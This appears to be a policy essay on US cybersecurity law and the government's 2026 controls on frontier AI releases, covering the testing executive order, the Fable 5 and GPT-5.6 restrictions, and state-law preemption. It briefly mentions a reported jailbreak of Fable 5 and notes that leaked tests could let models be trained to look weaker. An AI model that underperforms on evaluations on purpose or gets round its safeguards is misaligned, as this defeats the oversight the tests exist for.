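Congress returned to information sharing, the part of the 2012 debate that nearly everyone in business supported. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share indicators of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server or a sample of malware, with each other or with the government. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law. Sharing is voluntary, but companies that do it must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Reid had mocked the Chamber for waiting for something better, and the act gave it most of what it had requested in Ridge's testimony.

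| Measure | What it asked of companies | Who controlled the standards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2105 (February 2012) | Owners of the most critical systems would have to meet security requirements | DHS, after drafting with industry | The sponsors replaced it |
| S. 3414 (July 2012) | Owners could adopt approved practices in return for legal and practical rewards | A federal council, on the advice of each sector | The Senate twice failed to end debate |
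| NIST framework (2014) | Any organisation could use it | NIST, working with industry | In use, with little data on uptake |
| Information-sharing law (2015) | Any company could share threat data with legal protection | It set no security standards | In force until 11 December 2026 |

The law also required DHS to set up an automated system for exchanging indicators. DHS OIG (2022), the department's internal watchdog, found that the department had met the basic requirements but made limited progress on the quality of the information. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators fell by 93%, according to The Record's report on a later review. The average participant was therefore sharing about a sixth as much as before, which suggests that the system had lost a few very large contributors.

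CISA partly blamed the decline on a federal partner that had stopped sharing, while the inspector general blamed the lack of any plan to recruit and keep contributors, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The volume later recovered from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but one private company was responsible for most of the increase. With so few active members, a single participant can determine whether a voluntary system appears to be working.

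Companies also share information outside the official system, through industry groups and private contacts, and the law protects that too. According to Mondaq, a joint review by several inspectors general found sharing under the law adequate, though some barriers remained. Nobody has a good measure of how much private sharing the law caused, since companies were already doing some of it before 2015.

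Congress had written the law to expire after ten years, and it did, on 30 September 2025. BSA and many others had supported a renewal (Friedman, *BSA Backs CISA 2015 Reauthorization Bill*, 2025). Congress restored the law's protections about six weeks later in a temporary funding law, and they have depended on short extensions ever since. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not allow a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026), an issue that has almost nothing to do with sharing data about attacks.

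The current extension runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, and they now say AI-driven threats make it urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). If that fails, the decision will probably fall to the new Congress in January, when Paul may no longer chair the committee.

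Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty had possibly kept new organisations from starting. This is one practitioner's impression, and his members had already decided to share. If he is right, the legal protection matters most for persuading newcomers, while established groups can keep sharing for a while out of habit and trust. Daniel also wants Congress to add AI definitions, including one for distillation attacks.

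### Binding duties after major attacks

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had provided pipeline operators with voluntary security guidelines for about ten years when, on 7 May 2021, criminals locked some of Colonial Pipeline's business computers. Colonial carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east. The attackers had used a leaked password for an old remote-access account that had no second login check. Since 2018 the NIST framework had advised organisations to match the strength of their login checks to the risk.

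Colonial had also put off a security review that TSA had offered but could not require. Its chief executive told Congress that the company had not refused the review, and blamed the delay on the pandemic and an office move.

TSA issued its first binding directive 20 days after the attack. Pipeline companies had to report incidents within 12 hours, name a security coordinator available to officials at all hours, and compare their practices with the old voluntary guidelines. A second directive in July required specific protective measures, which operators complained were too rigid for the equipment that runs pipelines. TSA extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours, then in 2022 rewrote the second directive to set required results and let companies choose how to achieve them.

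This history supports both sides of the 2012 argument. The Chamber had warned that rules would be too prescriptive, and the first ones were. It had also warned that agencies would use existing powers to make voluntary standards mandatory, and TSA did. But TSA acted after a decade of voluntary guidelines and a fuel crisis, so a small push from Congress in 2012 did not cause the change. TSA also made its rules less prescriptive within about a year.

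The Colonial attack and the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to a widely used program, also persuaded Congress to require incident reports. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the government had until then relied largely on voluntary cooperation. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, passed in March 2022, requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Ridge had opposed any such requirement ten years earlier.

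The duty still does not apply to anyone, because it depends on a rule that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has not finished. CISA proposed a version in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in early November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a better fit with other federal rules. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said that the government gave "a lot of attention" to the fit with other rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

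CISA expected the proposed rule to cover about 316,000 organisations and cost them $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $400 a year each on average. Costs would vary widely, since most organisations would never have an incident to report and a few would have several. Agencies also have an interest in keeping such estimates low. Still, with an estimate this small, it is hard to believe that cost alone explains four and a half years of delay.

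EPA's attempt to regulate cybersecurity at water systems went worse. In March 2023, having abandoned its earlier view that voluntary partnerships were enough, the agency issued a memorandum telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of public water systems. The memorandum reinterpreted existing rules without the usual public comment period. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water associations joined them. They argued that EPA had exceeded its powers and imposed costs that states and small utilities could not afford. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

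Six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a control device at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device model came with a well-known default password. EPA's requirement would probably not have prevented the attack, because states normally inspect such systems only every three years. But an inspector could have found this kind of weakness in minutes.

The American Water Works Association, one of the two associations that had gone to court, proposed a body that would write binding cybersecurity rules for water utilities under EPA's supervision. It would be modelled on the body that already writes such rules for electricity. So some of the opposition to EPA was about who would write the rules and whether they would understand small utilities, and a different kind of binding rule might have satisfied those opponents.

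### What did the voluntary decade achieve?

The NIST framework gave engineers, executives and insurers a common vocabulary, which helps in a field where they often misunderstand each other. Organisations in many countries adopted it without any threat from Washington. BSA's coded checklist for early access to AI models borrows the framework's style, and probably some of its authority. The 2015 law removed a legal reason for companies to keep quiet about attacks. Neither the framework nor the law would have been likely in 2012, when Congress could not agree on much larger plans.

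In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration acknowledged these gains but judged that the lack of mandatory requirements had produced inadequate and inconsistent results. The administration wanted new rules, so it had a motive to say this, but the Colonial and Aliquippa cases support its judgment. Both organizations were missing precautions that free public guidance had recommended for years. A large bank with a security department will follow good advice because it stands to lose a great deal, but a town's water board may have nobody on staff who reads it.

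It is unclear how much better a law would have done. S. 2105 would have applied only to systems whose failure would be catastrophic, and a five-day pipeline closure might not have qualified. A legal duty can also fail when nobody enforces it, as in the water sector. Since 2018, Congress has required utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those from cyberattacks. EPA reported in 2024 that over 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were breaking basic requirements of that law.

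Electricity is the closest comparison. After the 2003 blackout, Congress allowed an industry body to write binding reliability standards under a federal regulator, and these have included cybersecurity since 2008. No cyberattack has caused a major American blackout since then, but none had before either. The regulator does at least know which companies comply, because auditors check, and the industry body can fine those that don't. The government never collected enough information about the voluntary framework to find out whether it was working.

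## Why do some groups object even to a voluntary government review?

The Chamber of Commerce opposed the 2012 cybersecurity bill partly because it expected voluntary standards to become compulsory. In May 2026 the same fear helped persuade President Trump not to sign an order on voluntary government testing of frontier AI models. He signed a slightly weaker version twelve days later, and by the end of June the government had restricted two companies' newest models. The objectors had predicted something like this, but it happened sooner than they expected and in a different way.

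### The order Trump nearly abandoned

On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI while technology executives were travelling to the White House for the ceremony. The draft would have let AI companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

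David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, had called him that day. Politico reported that Sacks feared the voluntary vetting would become a de facto licensing regime and slow down new models, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, made similar calls. These are press accounts of private conversations, and Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. According to Kahn, Sacks believes any federal regulation harms innovation, so he might have disliked the testing programme even if he had been sure it would stay voluntary.

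Still, he had some reason to worry about licensing. A week earlier Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested that the administration would review AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs before approving them for sale. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media.

The order Trump signed on 2 June gives the government 30 days of access, down from 90. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls this the only substantive change. The lobbying firm BGR also mentions a larger role for the Commerce Department and reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 days (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). A company that felt free to refuse would have little reason to argue over the number of days, so these officials probably expected refusal to be difficult, or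 at least expected the period to become normal practice.

### What the order sets up

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells agencies to develop classified benchmarks that test how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government can share its assessments with developers, but the public does not know the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials could therefore widen or narrow the review without telling anyone outside the government.

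A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to those partners, though press reports, including Michigan Public's, describe them as coming before public release. Ordinary customers could wait much longer, since the order, like BSA's proposal, sets no limit on the partner stage.

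The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. In principle it could spare software maintainers many of the duplicate reports they now receive, but the White House did not name any of the companies taking part.

The clause that disclaims licensing is narrower than it looks. It provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The order also preserves agencies' existing powers and gives companies no rights enforceable in court. Most executive orders contain these two provisions, so they are not a sign of bad faith. But they mean that the government can still restrict a model under another law, and that a developer cannot sue to enforce the order's promise of a voluntary system. A later president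 could also remove the licensing clause by signing a new order.

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That would offer some reassurance to a developer willing to go to court.

### Reactions to the order

BSA, which had asked the day before for a voluntary phased rollout, welcomed the order. But NetChoice, which expected a light touch while Trump was in office, feared that later administrations would not "honor his vision", according to MLex's *NetChoice warns future presidents could distort Trump cyber AI order* (2026). NetChoice lobbies the current administration, which gives it a reason to place the danger in later ones.

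The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if a developer cannot earn money from a model until the White House has vetted it, officials can demand concessions in return for approval. Those demands might start with safety and later extend to what the model is allowed to say.

Others thought the order did too little. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that it created the framework for a workable regulatory system but failed to make it mandatory. Amodei also wanted compulsory testing. They and Sacks saw much the same potential for a compulsory system in the order, but disagreed about whether one would be good.

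### Two interventions in June

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the company received a Commerce Department directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5. The department acted through a private "is-informed" letter, according to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*. Such a letter lets the department require a single company to get a licence for a particular export without publishing a rule. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban extended to Anthropic's foreign employees.

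Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over government records. The company presumably could not sort its users by nationality in that time, and it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic is defending its own product, but the government has not published an account that would let anyone check the company's claims.

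Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, Anthropic had already voluntarily done much of what the new order encouraged, and the government still forced it to withdraw the model. Other developers might therefore doubt that they would gain anything by volunteering.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Users began regaining access to Fable 5 the next day. For a few days before that, Mythos 5 had been available only to government-approved organisations.

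By then OpenAI was in a similar position without any legal order. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI had shown officials the model for a month and expected to stagger the launch. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer, or that it would start with only about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

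OpenAI complied on 26 June but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It released the model broadly on 9 July, after the administration had reportedly approved the release.

### Is this licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that such a system now exists. The think tank concedes that no single step created it, but argues that the government now sets secret standards, influences who gets early access and has decided when two leading developers could sell their models. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and the think tank doubts that OpenAI's consent was really voluntary.

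People with different politics doubt that the review is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that its author called the order an involuntary preapproval system when Trump signed it, and argues that events in June proved this correct. The journalist Timothy Lee had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and concluded from the limits on OpenAI that it was not (Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). Transformer offers a harsher explanation in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. It suspects that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had been fighting the Defense Department over safeguards on military uses of its models. The Center for American Progress allows that another administration might have acted against the same model.

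The label fits OpenAI's case better. The Anthropic directive came after release and was more like a product recall. It imposed a real legal requirement, although an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export law a strained fit for the directive. The Commerce Department had itself scrapped the rule that would have put model weights on its control list. OpenAI faced no legal requirement. It waited for permission because officials asked it to, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused.

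Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system, especially since both restrictions ended in under three weeks and the administration was still designing its review. Outsiders would need to know how the finished review works to tell whether the government has gone back to making voluntary requests or now routinely requires its approval.

### A framework that the public cannot read

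The administration says it completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. An unnamed official told reporters that the framework was not classified, but that this did not oblige the White House to publish it. The White House would not reveal the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It did invite staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to a briefing. According to an Axios report relayed by Techdirt, the framework excludes open models.

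Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the list of participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, then sued four agencies on 1 September to get a faster response. It first received 132 pages of records, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in November the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

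Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, lists open questions, including which models are covered and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). Limits on sharing could affect work already under way, since OpenAI gave a specialised model to Britain's AI testing body in April.

Some of the secrecy is sensible. If the tests leaked, a developer could train its model to look weaker on them, and hackers could use a public list of partners to find a dangerous model. But Protect Democracy has not asked for the classified tests, and publishing the criteria for choosing partners seems unlikely to help an attacker. The developers that attended the briefing have an advantage over smaller ones, which must guess at rules that might one day apply to them. BSA recommends a voluntary partnership that publishes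 its criteria and explains refusals, and the government's version falls well short of that.

### When is a slippery slope a good argument?

Sacks and NetChoice argued against a tolerable step because it might lead to an intolerable one. Whether this is a good argument depends on how much the first step adds to the danger. Suppose a voluntary review would bring a benefit *V*, and a mandatory system would do harm *H*. Let *p* be the chance of a mandatory system if the government sets up the voluntary review, and *q* the chance of one if it doesn't. The objection succeeds only if

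(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *V*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *H* is 100, *V* is 20 and *p* is 50%. If *q* is 10%, the review adds an expected harm of 40, twice its benefit, and the objection is sound. If *q* is 40%, the review adds an expected harm of only 10, and the objection fails even though a mandatory system is just as likely to follow. Someone who wants mandatory testing, as Amodei does, would treat *H* as a benefit and see the increased chance of a mandatory system as a reason to support the review.

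The order's critics have mostly argued in public that *p* is high, but *q* is probably high too. In a May poll that Kahn reports, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, ran the poll, and the wording may have raised these figures. But such large majorities suggest that there would be pressure for a mandatory system even without the order. A voluntary review that worked could reduce that pressure, making *p* lower than *q*.

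A voluntary review could also raise the chance of a mandatory one. Once the government has secret tests, trained staff and a definition of a covered model, it has done most of the work of building a licensing system. Companies that decline to take part begin to look suspicious, and customers may ask why a model wasn't reviewed. Voluntary measures do sometimes become mandatory, as the pipeline guidelines did after the Colonial attack, although the attack seems to have mattered more than the guidelines. But the NIST framework has stayed voluntary for private companies.

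The events of June 2026 support the slippery slope argument less than they seem to. Sacks had warned that a later president could make the voluntary procedure compulsory. The president who signed the order forced a model off the market just ten days later, but his administration used export powers that it had before he signed. It could have sent the same letter even if Sacks had succeeded in permanently blocking the order. The White House had also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to more companies in the spring. The June events are good evidence that this government is willing to control releases, but they provide little evidence about whether a voluntary review makes it more willing.

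A slippery-slope argument is more likely to be a tactic when the people making it show no interest in preventing the outcome they warn about. If NetChoice is mainly worried about future presidents, Congress could give the review an expiry date, or bar the government from using what it learns in a test to restrict a model without a separate legal process. Congress gave NIST's framework a similar safeguard in 2014. A group that rejects such limits probably objects to the review itself.

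Sacks's objection holds up better than his critics might expect. If Davis Wright Tremaine is right that only the number of days changed, the draft he opposed already contained the clause disclaiming licensing. He evidently did not trust that clause, and it did not protect Anthropic.

### When a binding rule protects companies better

Binding rules limit officials as well as companies, though companies usually think of them as limits on themselves. Hassett's comparison with drug approval illustrates this, because the FDA works under a detailed statute.

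| | Request to OpenAI | Letter to Anthropic | Drug approval by the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for the government's decision | None known | None known | Yes |
| Formal appeal | None | Very limited | A hearing, then a federal court |
| Delay or interruption | 13 days | 18 days | Usually 6 to 12 months of review |

OpenAI had nothing to appeal, because on paper it had agreed to the limits. Anthropic did receive a legal order, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or that the department had exceeded its powers altogether. That could easily have taken longer than 18 days, so negotiating made more sense even if the order was unlawful.

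Informal control also makes favouritism easier. A statute applies to every company that meets its definitions, and competitors can see when officials depart from it. Under secret criteria, an administration could hold back one developer's model and clear another's, and neither company could prove it. Officials could also make political demands about a model's content. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether the law treats model weights as speech. An informal system has no formal rules that could contain such protections. Anthropic's June commitments concerned security, so the fear of political demands remains hypothetical.

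The last row of the table is the best reason to prefer an informal review. Drug reviews take months, and a frontier model's lead over its competitors may last only four to seven months. A company that gets on well with officials might reasonably prefer a two-week delay with no rights to a six-month delay with an appeal at the end. Congress could set shorter deadlines for AI, but the agency would need enough skilled staff to meet them.

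A statute would not automatically stop officials from using informal routes either. If Congress created a testing system but left export powers unchanged, the Commerce Department could still send another letter. To protect companies, the law would have to make its own procedure the only way to block a model, or apply the same safeguards to every power that officials might use. The Center for American Progress recommends the second approach, with public disclosure and access to the courts whichever legal authority officials use.

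Some companies have begun to see the appeal of clearer law. On the day of the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June parts of the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation. A July Fortune headline quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling Washington's approach "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

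Most of BSA's members have less reason to change their minds. The June restrictions affected them mainly as customers, who lost a tool for a few weeks. Informal control has done them little harm so far, even though it gives the few developers it targets almost no protection.

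## How does the push to override state laws fit in?

The federal government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but the states have written most of the American law on frontier AI safety. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. BSA's voluntary partnership would leave all three in force. Federal law overrides only the state laws that conflict with it, and a voluntary program creates no legal duties for them to conflict with. A company could therefore join the partnership and still have to give California a safety report.

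An association that wants federal practice to stay voluntary and one rule for the whole country needs Congress to preempt state law. A voluntary scheme could help it make the case, because lobbyists could argue that the federal government is already handling the issue.

### What the states require

The three laws are similar, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Only Illinois requires independent audits.

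These duties are fairly light. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework with a cursory description of its practices, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

### Four ways to override a state rule

Preemption can take several forms, and Illinois's audit rule would fare differently under each.

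| Form | What Congress does | What happens to Illinois's audit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Bars states from regulating AI for some years, with or without a federal rule | Illinois cannot enforce it, and nothing need replace it |
| Ceiling | Sets a national audit rule and bars stricter ones | The national rule replaces it, even if Illinois's audits are tougher |
| Floor | Sets a minimum audit rule | It survives if it protects people at least as well |
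| Preemption limited to matters Congress has regulated | Overrides state law only on the subjects that the federal law covers | It falls if the federal law covers audits and survives if that law covers only disclosure |

Limited preemption usually stops states from setting stricter rules than the federal law on the subject it covers, so its effect depends heavily on how Congress defines that subject. Under a federal law that only required developers to publish a safety framework, Illinois could keep its audits if Congress defined the subject as "disclosure", but not if Congress defined it as "frontier AI safety".

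BSA has suggested exempting companies that meet a voluntary federal standard from state transparency duties. Of the associations' proposals, this comes closest to letting a voluntary scheme override state law. A company that stopped meeting the standard would presumably lose the exemption, so companies would meet the standard mainly to avoid the state duties. If Congress also abolished those duties, companies would have much less reason to meet the standard.

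### From a moratorium to a precise ceiling

The first and bluntest attempt to override state AI laws came in 2025, when the House put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI rules into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package, with no federal rules to replace them. The moratorium also threatened city ordinances, including one in Portland that Hung (2026) discusses.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to federal money for broadband after the official who interprets the chamber's rules raised concerns. States that wanted the money would have to stop regulating AI. The bill added $500 million to the broadband programme, but the Center for American Progress (2025) argued that Cruz's wording probably put the programme's whole $42.5 billion at risk. Supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove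 it from the bill.

S&P Global (2025) reported that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still backing a moratorium that November, perhaps through the annual defence bill or an executive order. On 11 December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws counted as "onerous" would also lose some broadband money. A president cannot override a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

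In January 2026, BSA followed with a narrower principle, "Preempt With Precision". Congress would override state laws only on issues it regulated itself, so states would keep their role in areas such as consumer protection, fraud and the workplace. BSA presented this partly as a way to get votes from both parties, which was sensible after a 99 to 1 defeat.

In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in draft in June, would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model. Bullock describes the draft as a trade in which Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, accepted real duties for AI developers, and Trahan, who wrote that Mythos Preview's hacking skills had prompted her to act, accepted broad preemption.

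The freeze was broader than it looked because "development" included training a model and testing it before release, and Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, whatever its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be struck down if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office accepted that the draft would preempt AB 2013, a California law that makes developers describe their training data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry,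 civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tier below.

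| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
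| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a federally licensed verifier judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as help with a cyber weapon that could cause more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order. No official could restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way, which would rule out some of the improvised control of June 2026. But officials could probably still use export law if they gave a different reason, such as access by foreigners.

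In return, states could no longer place "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas that Section 9(b) lists: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. The July version of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. This is very close to BSA's principle. A federal audit rule would replace the one in Illinois. Unlike the June draft, Section 9 has no expiry date.

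Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. California's own whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a bigger problem. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computing power than that. The bill's duties might therefore not apply to many of the models that prompted it. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though the bill directs officials to consider more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower it.

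The existing state laws use the same threshold and have the same gap. States could amend them, but it is unclear whether Section 9 would allow that. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of models above the threshold, so states could argue that they remain free to require disclosure and audits for models below it. The clause on incident reporting is broader, covering security incidents involving any AI model. If thieves stole a model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the federal law would not require its developer to report the theft, and states could not pass an AI law requiring it to.

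### Anthropic's bill and the move to a floor

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could block a model without going to court first, and a court could generally review the order only once it was final. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had publicly asked for government power to block dangerous releases,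 but its private draft made that power hard to use, so a company's general support for regulation is weak evidence of the terms it will accept.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that turns Section 9(b) into a minimum standard. State laws more protective than the bill would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet available. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to start again in a House that Democrats control.

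A federal floor would raise standards in states without rules but would not relieve developers of the strictest state requirements. The June draft, for example, gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does. That would become the limit everywhere under a ceiling. Under a floor, New York's 72-hour limit would still apply, and a developer that sells in every state would in practice work to that deadline.

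### How good is the case for one national rule?

Companies that operate across the country often follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, because running different versions of a product is expensive. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber, argue that small firms suffer most from this. They report that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting AI laws, and that a third would cut back their use of AI if they faced rules like those of Colorado and California.

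The Chamber's most dramatic figure is a loss of up to 713,000 jobs by 2030. The Chamber reached it by taking the projected effects of a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems and extending them to the whole country. Bullock notes that Colorado has since replaced that law with a milder one. The Chamber's scenario therefore assumes a nationwide rule that Colorado itself has abandoned. Colorado's change also suggests that states can correct their mistakes.

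These worries are mostly about laws on how businesses use AI. A coffee shop owner, the Chamber's example, does not train frontier models and has no obligations under SB 53. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill would cover only a "handful of companies" and not start-ups, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Those companies face three state laws that are nearly the same, and a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford to file similar reports in California and New York. Compliance costs are a better argument against the state laws the FRONTIER Act would leave in place than against those it would override.

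The expertise argument is stronger for frontier models. Bullock points out that Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted" standards but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Since each AI company would choose and pay its own auditor, he expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and police conflicts of interest. Federal officials also have the classified knowledge needed to judge a model that can break into computer systems, and sensitive incident reports could leak from fewer places if they went to one national body.

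These are good reasons to pass a federal law, but weaker reasons to stop states from adding to it. Federal expertise helps only if officials use it, and Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Under a ceiling, a state could do nothing about a federal agency that neglected its job. The sponsors partly dealt with this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and enforce the federal rules. Defending the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said this would keep Washington from being "a single point of failure". State enforcement helps if a federal regulator fails to enforce the rules, but not if it writes weak ones.

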